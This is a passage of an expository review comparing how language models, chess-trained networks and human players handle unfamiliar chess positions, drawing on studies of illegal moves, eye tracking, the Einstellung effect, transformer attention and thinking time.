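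The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each received the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the pieces row by row as letters, and had to reply with its best move and a short reason. Stockfish measured each move's centipawn loss, capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counted as 1,000.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of about 12 centipawns per move in common positions, which is the level of a strong player. In random positions it lost 299, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, although it used about five times as many tokens. With minimal reasoning, it lost about 50 in common positions and 850 in random ones. Gemini and Claude, at their lowest reasoning settings, lost 14 and 35 in common positions and 729 and 830 in random ones.

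Illegal moves, which the table gives as a percentage of all answers, also became more frequent. Each model wrote its move in two notations. The GPT rows use the start and end squares, and the Gemini and Claude rows use standard chess notation.

| Model | Common | Novel | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
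| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The test's format partly explains Claude's 72 per cent. The experimenters cut its answers off at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude began to reason in prose and reached that limit, usually before giving a legal move. Without those answers, the rate is 54 per cent.

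Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models fail to apply the rules reliably outside familiar positions. They also suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

### How much of the decline is difficulty

For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, the self-play network with search, for two seconds per position. It lost an average of 3.9 centipawns in common positions and 53.7 in random ones. Leela played far better than any of the language models, but its average loss still rose by a factor of 14. The factor for GPT-5 was about 16 with minimal reasoning and 25 with moderate reasoning. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning therefore declined only slightly more than Leela in relative terms, but far more in centipawns.

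Random positions are probably harder to play well. One side is often far ahead, pieces stand unprotected, and a single mistake can lose a queen. But Leela is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because its network also learned from positions that arise in games and may be less accurate on random ones. A search program that judged positions only by counting pieces would be a better control, because it doesn't rely on learned patterns.

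Leela made no illegal moves, but that doesn't help with this question because its software generates the list of legal moves and the network only chooses among them.

The data on reasoning are stronger than the argument based on them. Each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5 per cent in common positions and by only 3.8 per cent in random ones. But over the whole answer, reasoning cut the loss in random positions by 65 per cent. The gain per token was low largely because the model wrote so many tokens. A person who thought five times as long about a strange position would probably also gain less per minute.

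### Overlooked checks

In 54 per cent of the random positions, the player to move is in check, compared with 0.4 per cent of the common ones. In a quiet opening, almost any move a piece can make is legal, so a system that moved each piece correctly but took no account of attacks on its own king would rarely make an illegal move. When the king is in check, most of those moves are illegal.

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random positions where its king was in check and in 0.9 per cent of the rest. About 97 per cent of its illegal moves on random boards were failures to deal with a check. In one position, White had to move the king or capture the piece attacking it. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured something else with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning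 captured the attacker, which was legal but gave up a winning position.

So the table's last column partly reflects a tendency to overlook checks, which common positions rarely expose. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also played illegally far more often on the 17 novel boards with check than on the other novel boards. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model would overlook some checks in more natural positions too. Unfamiliarity still seems to matter for the weaker models. When Pleiss and colleagues left out every position with check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 per cent on novel boards to 51.7 per cent on random ones.

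### A network trained only on chess

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a network that only plays chess followed the rules much better. It has about 270 million parameters (learned, adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the move Stockfish chose. The network takes a position in FEN and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing one that is illegal in that position.

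Before training, the experimenters removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Either can happen only after a pawn reaches the last row and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on these positions and on others further from its experience. The table gives the percentage of its moves that were legal, that matched Stockfish's first choice, and that were among Stockfish's ten best.

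| Test positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The knights-and-rooks boards are the most extreme. White has a king, two to four rooks and between three and fifteen knights, and Black has only a king. The network still moved legally nine times out of ten, but its choices hardly ever agreed with Stockfish's. White has very roughly 70 legal moves on such a board, so a random choice would be one of the ten best about 14 per cent of the time, and the network did no better.

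That result fits a system that has learned the rules more generally than it has learned good play, but measuring agreement with Stockfish makes the collapse in move quality look more complete than it is. With such a large advantage, White may have dozens of winning moves, and Stockfish's ranking of them hardly matters. Centipawn loss, or the number of moves the network needs to give checkmate, would be a better measure here.

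Matching the engine means more in puzzles, because only one move is good. The network found Stockfish's move in 70.5 per cent of ordinary puzzles and in 67.7 per cent of those with the excluded combinations of pieces. That is a very small drop, given that it had never seen such positions. But these puzzles come from real games, and they may look quite normal apart from an extra queen or an odd bishop.

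### Chess960

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row, with the same order for both sides. Only the castling rules change, but memorised openings no longer apply. It is therefore a milder test than scattering the pieces, and people also play it.

The chess network carried over some habits from normal chess that do not fit shuffled positions. It opened by moving the queen's pawn or the pawn next to it two squares in 695 of the 959 shuffled starting positions (the 960th is the normal one). Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 267, and its choice depended much more on how the pieces were arranged.

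Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 per cent in standard chess, finishing third of six, and 36 per cent in Chess960, finishing fifth. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so it should lose little strength when the openings change. On the website Lichess, however, where the network played people and other programs, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same (1550 and 1571).

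Human opponents may also depend on memorised openings, and so lose as much strength in Chess960 as the network does. If so, the network's decline is rather humanlike. The ratings support this only weakly, because they come from different pools of players, and people made up only 57 per cent of the opponents in Chess960 and 14 per cent in standard chess.

### Why the results on rules differ

The chess network was trained on the test task itself, turning a FEN line into a move. It did this about 2.5 billion times, as its training went through the 525 million positions almost five times. A general language model learns chess from whatever game records, books and discussions its training text contains, and must write its move as text. The chess network processes FEN one character at a time, while a language model divides text into tokens that suit common strings, so it may split the FEN of a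 random board into unusual fragments. Pleiss and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test other ways of presenting the board.

Training data can greatly affect how often a model makes legal moves, even when the design of the network stays the same. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained versions of a small language model only on chess positions and their best moves. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and made legal moves 98.5 per cent of the time on a set of checkmate puzzles. Another learned from 54,681 positions in games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself, and made legal moves only 28.3 per cent of the time. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position, but the puzzle training set was also more than 200 times larger.

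The data and training method also affect which rules a network breaks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a search for move sequences that cause chess-trained networks to make illegal moves. Networks trained on random games failed mostly on king moves, while those trained to predict the next move in large, curated collections of games failed mostly on pawn moves.

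The two main studies also tested different rules. On the knights-and-rooks boards, Black has no piece that could give check, so the rule GPT-5 broke most often rarely applies. On random boards without check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning moved illegally 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for the chess network on the knights-and-rooks boards. The boards are too different for a direct comparison, but the figures do not show that the chess network follows the rules better than GPT-5 does when it reasons. They do suggest that the network follows them better than language models that answer at once.

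Some evidence suggests that the chess network takes account of threats to its king. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. The network made an illegal move in only four of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece on the board. Those were its only illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces.

### What people would do

Human experts also rely on familiar patterns, so a decline in an AI's move quality on unfamiliar boards is not by itself evidence of a nonhuman process. When the pieces are placed at random, experts lose most of their advantage in recall, though Gobet and Simon showed that a little of it remains. However, recall is a different task from choosing a move, and a master who cannot remember a random board might still calculate well while looking at it.

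Human data on choosing moves in such positions are scarce. Pleiss and colleagues tested no people and list a human study as future work. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) provides some related data, using a benchmark of 100 positions from computer games that began with six random moves by each side. Five players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and found the best move in 40 to 75 per cent of them, typically after several minutes' thought. These positions resemble the novel ones more than the random ones. The players did not solve a matching set from normal games, so it is unclear how much the random openings lowered their scores.

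On the legality of moves, Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks in a simplified setting. When letters replaced the usual piece symbols, both groups slowed down but still made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. If this carries over to full boards, people should take longer over an unfamiliar position but still make legal moves.

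A rising rate of illegal moves would then be a sign of a different process, but the strength of that evidence depends on the conditions. A model at its lowest reasoning setting is like a person who hears a list of pieces and must name a move at once, without a board. Many players would probably overlook a check that way. The errors of GPT-5 with moderate reasoning are stronger evidence. It used an average of 17,000 tokens on each random board and still failed to answer more than a fifth of the checks, while a person with that much time would only have to look along the lines leading to the king.

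An experiment could settle much of this by giving people and models the same random boards, half of them with a king in check. Some people would see a board and have plenty of time, while others would get only the FEN text and a few seconds. If the second group overlooked checks as often as the fast models do, the models' errors would reflect the test conditions rather than a nonhuman way of choosing moves.

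### Newer models

The language models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. At the end of 2025, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reported that many leading models struggled to beat an opponent that moved at random, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. In late 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave GPT-6 Astra a rating of 1996 after 61 games and Gemini 4 Argon a rating of 2025 after 36 games, on a scale meant to approximate Lichess players' ratings.

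On chessbenchllm, a model gets one chance to correct an illegal move and forfeits the game if it makes a second, so these two models can't be making illegal moves often in ordinary games. But the site also supplies a drawn board and the moves so far, which make the position easier to track than FEN alone does.

Good results in full games do not guarantee legal play on random boards. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes an earlier chess competition between language models, in which Gemini 3 Flash had one of the two highest ratings. Google says there that the models use pattern recognition to reduce the search, "an approach that mirrors human play". At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash played illegal moves on more than half of the random boards.

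Newer models have also made one of the wider arguments about unfamiliar tasks out of date. Pleiss and colleagues mention that leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, when it was released. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, and wrote out the mechanics of the games as logical rules. A model that can do this may well no longer overlook checks on random boards, but neither this result nor the chess ratings test that directly. The 1,500 positions are public, so researchers could test the newer models and human players on them.

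## Eye movements and machine attention

We can see from a system's moves and rule violations when it goes wrong, but not which parts of the board it was using. Researchers can partly infer this for human players by recording where they look. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze, so the eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). An eye tracker records a player's fixations throughout the search for a move, whereas the move comes only at the end.

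People also see the area around the point of gaze, though less sharply. Experimenters can test how much of it players use by adding a gaze-contingent window. A computer tracks the player's eyes, shows the pieces inside a circle centred on the gaze, and masks the rest of the board. If players do worse when the circle shrinks, they must have been using the newly masked area.

### What experts see at a glance

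*Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) combined this window with a spot-the-difference task. A board with 20 pieces appeared for one second, the screen went blank for a tenth of a second, and the board returned with one piece replaced by a different piece of the same colour. The two versions alternated until the participant found the changing piece. People are bad at this task, but it requires no knowledge of chess, so the study could include 16 novices alongside eight intermediate players (average rating 1483) and eight experts (average rating 2278).

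Half the boards came from real games. For the others, the experimenters took real positions and swapped the pieces around among the occupied squares, so the layout stayed the same but the chess relations disappeared. Participants saw the pieces inside a window, and grey blobs replaced those outside it. After every eight trials, the experimenters enlarged the window if the participant had been slower than a benchmark based on their own times without a window, and shrank it if faster. The size it settled at was the participant's visual span.

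Experts' span on real positions was much larger than their span on scrambled ones, and much larger than the other two groups' span on either kind. The three groups did not differ reliably on scrambled positions. The experts' advantage therefore came from familiarity with chess positions, not better eyesight, which matches the results on recall.

Reingold and colleagues gave a second task to 40 other people, who saw a board of only nine squares, with a black king in a top corner and one or two white pieces, and had to say whether the king was in check. Participants began each trial looking at the centre square, which was always empty. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9 per cent of trials, compared with 1.6 per cent for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations than the other participants, and more of those fell between pieces, as one would expect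 if they were taking in a group of pieces as a chunk.

The experimenters also replaced the usual piece symbols with letters in half the trials. With letters, the experts made more fixations, and more of them on individual pieces, while the novices' number of fixations hardly changed. Gaze was the more sensitive process measure here, because the effect of letters on response times and error rates did not differ reliably between the groups.

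### Shrinking the window

de Winter, Koelmans and colleagues (2023), in *A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess?*, used the window in a memory task. Five experts, five intermediate players and five novices looked at each position for 20 seconds and then had a minute to rebuild it. Outside the window, the screen was plain grey, so they could not even see which squares were occupied. The table gives the percentage of pieces that each group placed correctly.

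| Width of window | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 squares | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| 3.7 squares | 74 | 42 | 34 |
| 5.5 squares | 81 | 48 | 38 |
| 7.3 squares | 81 | 51 | 37 |
| Whole board | 81 | 56 | 34 |

With the smallest window, the experts' score fell by 42 percentage points and the novices' by 13. Part of this difference arises because the experts' score was higher to begin with. The relative drops were closer, at about half for the experts and a little over a third for the novices. The experts also did nearly as well with a window less than four squares wide as with the whole board.

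That does not mean an expert's visual span is four squares wide. De Winter and colleagues point out that experts may have inferred some of the hidden pieces from their knowledge of chess. A player who sees a castled king and two of the pawns in front of it can guess where the third is. The participants could also move the window for 20 seconds, so they had time to piece the board together from several glimpses.

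### Mating problems on a real board

In *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues had 58 men wear eye-tracking glasses while solving chess problems at a wooden board. The men had up to 150 seconds for each of 11 problems, which ranged from mate in one move to mate in six. On the four easiest problems, the 17 experts averaged 36 fixations and the 21 novices averaged 257. On the three hardest, the experts averaged 310 and the novices 446.

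Most of that gap reflects how long the players took. On the easy problems, experts took 13 seconds on average and novices 81, but both made about three fixations a second. A low number of fixations is therefore weak evidence of a different way of looking, because anyone who finishes sooner will make fewer.

The share of fixations on empty squares does not depend on time in this way. On easy problems it was 60 per cent for experts and 51 per cent for novices, and on medium ones it was 72 and 58 per cent. On the hardest problems the shares were nearly equal, at 49 per cent for experts and 50 per cent for novices. In the first four seconds of these problems, however, experts made 8.4 fixations on empty squares and novices made 5.0.

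Küchelmann and colleagues take the results as support for chunking, since a player who recognises a group of pieces can look at the middle of it. But the solution to a mating problem is often to move a piece to an empty square, and a player who has found that move will look there too. Looking between pieces is better evidence of chunking in the nine-square task, where nobody had to plan a move.

### The Einstellung effect

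Gaze can also reveal something that players don't know. The Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, occurs when the first idea that comes to mind stops a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-measuring problems. Asked to measure 20 units with jugs that held 23, 49 and 3, many people used 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, the method that had solved the earlier problems, and missed the simpler 23 − 3.

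Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of chess experts as they looked for the quickest win in a position that contained a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. A second group saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate but not the shorter mate.

Both groups were players rated about 600 points above average. The same three psychologists report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) that nobody who saw the first board found the shorter mate, while everybody who saw the second did. The shorter mate was evidently not too hard for players of this strength.

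All the players with the first board found the smothered mate quickly and then said they were looking for a shorter one. They still looked mostly at the squares that mattered only for the smothered mate, and little at those needed for the shorter mate. The players with the second board at first divided their gaze about equally between the two sets of squares. Shortly before they announced the solution, they began to concentrate on the squares it required.

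The players' answers alone could not have revealed this. Someone who answers "smothered mate" may have examined the shorter line and misjudged it, or may never have considered it. The players' verbal reports suggested a thorough search that failed, but the gaze records suggest that they had hardly begun to look for alternatives. The players seem to have believed their own reports. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) recall in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* that one player, on learning that the quick mate had been available, insisted that it must have been a different problem.

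Eye movements are an incomplete record of what a player considers, because experts see a good deal without looking straight at it. Two of the squares needed for the shorter mate are next to g8, one of the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, so a player looking at g8 could probably see the pieces on those two squares as well.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, avoided most of this problem by putting the familiar move in one corner of the board and the best move somewhere else. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight of 17 experts and eight of 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at that corner until they answered, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most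 of the novices rejected it and looked away from that corner.

Sheridan and Reingold also found that total looking time can mislead. The experts who chose the best move kept returning to the corner for short visits, apparently to check how that move would affect the pieces there. The number and length of the visits distinguish this checking from being stuck on the first idea, but total looking time does not. Interviews showed that most of the players who chose the familiar move thought it would improve White's position, while six had not ruled out that it led to checkmate.

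One could give the two boards from the smothered mate experiment to a policy network, but its moves would be hard to interpret. Both mates begin with the same queen check, so the test would have to start from the second move. Training a network to win may not make it favor a mate in three over a mate in five. And because any network's move probabilities must add up to one, ruling out the smothered mate would raise the probability of other moves even if the familiar idea had not been blocking them.

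### CHREST's simulated eye

CHREST, the program that models chess players' memory, also models their eye movements. Lane, Gobet and Smith explain in *Attention Mechanisms in the CHREST Cognitive Architecture* how the program chooses where to look next. When it recognises a pattern with further branches in its discrimination net, it looks at a square that one of those branches tests. After recognising a white king on g1 with pawns on f2 and g2, for example, it may look at h2 to check for another pawn.

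When the program finds no suggestion in memory, it falls back on simpler rules. It may look at a piece it has not yet seen, a square that the current piece attacks, or a place where kings usually stand. If these rules also fail, it picks a square at random. It also skips a usable rule 10 per cent of the time, which makes its behaviour less regular.

CHREST's developers compared the program with players whose eye movements de Groot and Gobet had recorded during brief looks at a position. The masters' fixations averaged 260 milliseconds and the novices' 310, compared with 272 and 315 in the simulations. In both the human data and the simulations, novices' fixations varied more, and masters covered more of the board, including more of the important squares. The master version of CHREST has more stored patterns, so memory guides more of its fixations.

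These matches are impressive, but the human result does not hold in every task. In the check-detection task, fixations lasted about as long for experts as for novices. Küchelmann and colleagues found no reliable difference either. In de Winter and colleagues' study, the experts' typical fixation during puzzle solving was longer, at 255 milliseconds against 200. A model of experts' eye movements should explain why the difference changes with the task. Experts who have to choose a move may start calculating sooner, while novices are still finding the pieces.

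CHREST also doesn't play as well as masters do. A variant called CHUMP links stored patterns to moves from master games and chooses a move by tallying votes from the patterns it recognises. Lane and colleagues describe its level of play as rather low and attribute this to its inability to look ahead. A program can therefore look at the board much as a master does and still lack much of the process a master uses to choose a move.

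### Predicting where people look

A network can also learn to predict players' gaze without playing chess. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction using eye-tracking* (Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to turn a picture of a chessboard into a saliency map, which gives the probability that a person will look at each point. Part of the network had already learned to recognise objects in photographs.

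The gaze data came from 30 players who tried to solve 11 checkmate problems. Individual gaze maps were too sparse for training, so the researchers averaged all the players' maps for each problem, which left 11 maps. They expanded these into 6,600 examples by cutting the boards into smaller sections, reversing the colours and turning the board around.

The researchers made a second, much larger set of maps from about 2,000 online games, without recording anyone's eye movements. They assumed that a player looks at the piece about to move and at its destination, glances along the path between them, and looks at the enemy king if the move gives check. A network trained on these maps learns the researchers' assumptions about gaze along with the players' choice of moves.

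Le Louedec and colleagues report that the network produced meaningful maps for positions it had not seen and scored well on standard measures. This result is useful for predicting gaze, but it is little evidence of whether the network and human players use similar processes. Averaging the maps removed the differences between experts and beginners, which the psychologists' experiments studied. More importantly, the network's output is gaze, so it could predict every fixation correctly without using the board as a player does.

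### Attention weights

Language models and many recent chess programs use transformers, which are networks with a mechanism called attention. The name suggests a comparison with human gaze. In a language model, attention passes information between tokens, which are pieces of text. Chessformer, a recent design for chess networks, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so its attention passes information between squares.

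In the standard version, the network computes three lists of numbers for each square i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that square i gives to square j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over all 64 squares. The weights for each square i therefore add up to one. The network then updates square i with the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. One set of these weights is a map with 64 rows and 64 columns. The row for g8, for example, gives the weight of every square on the board in the update of g8. If the weights were large for squares a knight's move away, the map would look very much like a player checking for knight attacks.

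Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A network with ten layers of eight heads would produce 80 attention maps for a single position, or 327,680 weights. To compare them with human gaze, a researcher has to choose among the heads and among the rows of each map. With so many maps, some will resemble gaze by chance, so the researcher should choose the map on one set of positions and test it on another.

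The maps also lack the order in time that makes gaze informative. The network's layers run in sequence, but each one updates all 64 squares at once, and the network receives the whole board in equal detail from the start. It has no equivalent of a player looking at one corner, missing something in another and then coming back. In the Einstellung experiments, the evidence was that players kept looking at the same squares. A single pass through a network uses a fixed number of layers, however hard the position is.

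A large weight may also have little effect on the move. If each value were a single number, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.01 would contribute 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 2 would contribute 0.2, over 20 times as much. Later layers may also not use an earlier layer's output. After the first few layers, the numbers stored for g8 also contain information from other squares, so a high weight on g8 may reflect a bishop on the far side of the board.

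Like machine attention, gaze doesn't always show what information is being used, since a player can stare at a piece and learn nothing from it. Psychologists addressed this by using a gaze-contingent window to change what the player can see and measuring the effect on performance. The same method would work for networks.

### Hiding squares from people and networks

A fair comparison would hide the same parts of the same positions from people and networks and measure how much worse each one plays. The effect of hiding a square is the centipawn loss with that square hidden minus the centipawn loss with the whole board visible. Repeating this for every square produces a map of how much each one matters, in the same units for people and networks, so they can be compared without deciding which attention head corresponds to the eyes.

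Masking a square by emptying it gives the network a position with no piece there, which may turn a good move into a blunder. The network needs a separate symbol for "unknown" and training with that symbol, or its play may suffer just because the input is unfamiliar. In the human experiments, Reingold and colleagues' grey blobs showed that a square was occupied but not by which piece, while de Winter and colleagues' grey screen also hid whether it was occupied. The network's symbols should match whichever version the people see.

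A network that takes in the board once has no equivalent of a window that follows a player's eyes, so it would be simpler to keep the visible area fixed for both the players and the network. De Winter and colleagues also recommend fixed windows for future studies of people, because they would show more clearly how much players infer about pieces they cannot have seen. Each player should see only one version of a position, because they will remember it, and the other versions should go to players of similar strength.

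Some agreement between the maps would be unsurprising, since hiding the queen that is about to give mate should hurt any competent player, human or not. Hiding pieces that are easy to guess, such as the pawns in front of a castled king, would be more informative. Experts should lose little from this in a normal position and more in a scrambled one, where their knowledge of chess doesn't help them fill the gap. A conventional search engine with no such knowledge couldn't fill the gap in either position.

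Another test could vary the distance between visible squares. An experimenter could show people and networks the same number of squares, either in one block or scattered across the board, with equally important pieces in both sets. People should do better with the block because they can take it in at a glance and recognise the chunks in it. If a network's performance dropped by about the same amount in both cases, it would not share people's difficulty with scattered squares, even if one of its attention maps looked just like a master's gaze pattern.

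## Thinking time and reasoning aloud

An eye tracker can show that a player keeps looking back at one corner of the board, but not what the player is working out. To learn what players were thinking, de Groot told them to choose a move as they would in a tournament and to say whatever went through their minds. His volunteers ranged from club players to grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

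### Thinking aloud at the board

The grandmasters usually began by assessing the position and soon discussed a few moves, including the best one. Weaker players often spent their time on moves that the grandmasters never mentioned. In one position, five grandmasters considered an average of about 35 moves across all their lines, and five expert-level players considered almost as many, about 31. The longest lines in both groups ran to just under seven half-moves (moves by one side).

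The transcripts also show that De Groot's players often went back to the same first move several times, sometimes at once and sometimes after looking at something else. This habit is known as progressive deepening. A player might look at a knight capture, see that Black recaptures, and dislike the result. After a minute on a quiet rook move, the player might return to the knight capture, follow it two moves further, and notice a check that wins the piece back. The next time, the player might try a different reply for Black.

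This habit suits a small short-term memory, because the player only has to remember a first move and a rough verdict on it, rather than a whole tree of variations, and can rebuild the line from the board. Stockfish's search is only loosely similar. It also goes over the same lines repeatedly, one half-move deeper each time, but it covers all the moves it hasn't ruled out and uses the shallower results to decide which to examine first. A player returns to one or two moves, often because another line has suggested a new idea.

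### When to believe what people say

Psychologists had distrusted people's reports of their own thinking since the early twentieth century, when trained observers in different laboratories gave contradictory ones. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for. People can say aloud the thoughts currently in short-term memory. Putting a mental picture, such as a bishop's diagonal, into words slows them down but does not change the order of their thoughts. But if the experimenter asks them to explain or justify what they are doing, they have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they solve the problem.

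Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) reviewed 94 studies and found support for the distinction. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did, whereas explaining their thoughts did affect their performance.

De Groot's instructions were of the safer kind, but they could only bring out thoughts the players were aware of. Ericsson and Simon argue that people cannot report steps that have become automatic through practice. A master can describe the moves that would follow a knight sacrifice, but not how the sacrifice came to mind. Think-aloud reports are therefore better evidence of calculation than of recognition, but chunking theory attributes most of a master's advantage to recognition.

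### Estimating depth from moves

Later think-aloud studies by Neil Charness suggested that stronger players do search deeper. De Groot may have missed this because he compared so few players, nearly all of them strong. Researchers can also estimate search depth from players' moves, without relying on what players say.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) did this with a game much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores a position by its features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then searches ahead from the most promising moves, drops the ones that look weak, and sometimes leaves out a feature.

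Suppose a move creates two threats and the opponent can block only one. A player who looks one half-move ahead has no special reason to choose it, but a player who looks three half-moves ahead will see the win. Researchers can estimate a player's planning depth by finding the model settings that make the player's actual moves over many positions most probable. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players planned deeper and overlooked fewer features, and that planning depth increased with practice.

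The estimate depends on which features the model includes. If a player has learned to recognise the double threat as a pattern and the model lacks that feature, the model will overestimate how much the player looks ahead. Moves alone also can't distinguish explicit search from look-ahead inside a network.

### When players stop to think

Thinking time raises a different question, which is how players decide that a position deserves more thought. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games on Lichess. For each position, they compared the move that Stockfish prefers after looking one half-move ahead with the best move it finds by searching to depth 15. The benefit of thinking is

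ΔU = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice),

where U is the player's chance of winning after the move, according to the deep search. If the shallow choice leaves a 35 per cent chance of winning and the deep choice leaves 60 per cent, the benefit is 0.25. If both searches choose the same move, it is zero. In one of their examples, the shallow search has Black's queen take a pawn. The deep search shows that this leaves Black's king open to a rook sacrifice and checkmate, and offers an exchange of queens instead.

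Players spent longer on positions where thinking would help more. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit more than weaker players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest. The difference remained when they replaced the shallow search with a network trained to imitate weaker players, so it did not arise merely because Stockfish's first choices resemble those of strong players. Within a single player's game, the correlation between time and benefit was about 0.1 to 0.2, so the benefit explains little of the time spent on any one move.

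Because a player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. For each of the five moves that look best at first sight, they used a bell curve of possible values centred on the move's shallow evaluation. When the curves overlap a lot, further thought has a good chance of changing the choice. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did, even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, such as an endgame in which the natural king move was the only one that held. The calculation still uses some hindsight, because the width of each curve is the difference between the move's shallow and deep evaluations.

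Thinking also carries a risk, since players lose when their clock runs out. Russek and colleagues measured how winning chances fell as time ran down and worked out how long a player should be willing to think for a given benefit. These times rose quickly with the benefit when it was small and more slowly when it was large, as the players' actual times did. But the players were slowest in the middle of the game, rather than speeding up steadily as their clocks ran down. They were faster at the start, probably because they had prepared their openings.

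These results concern the benefit of thinking time and don't show what steps players take while thinking. Russek and colleagues place their prediction at Marr's computational level and leave open how players judge that a position needs thought. Many chess engines also manage their time, for example by searching longer in complicated positions. Any system that has limited time and uses it sensibly should behave this way, whether it thinks in chunks or searches millions of positions. A policy network can't, because it makes the same single pass for every position.

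### Seconds and tokens

Language models that write a reasoning trace can use more computation on some problems than on others. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and others, compares the number of tokens in each trace with people's response times. MIT News describes the study in *The cost of thinking*.

The comparison covered seven tasks, with arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words counted as two. The table's figures come from two later studies that reused the tasks. Those for the visual puzzles are from Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), and the others are from Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026).

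| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 people |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Working out an order from pairwise comparisons | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgements about short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| Visual puzzles with coloured grids (ARC) | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

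The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces, with an average correlation of 0.57. When de Varda and colleagues compared the averages for whole tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and produced the models' shortest traces, while the visual puzzles took the most time and produced the longest traces.

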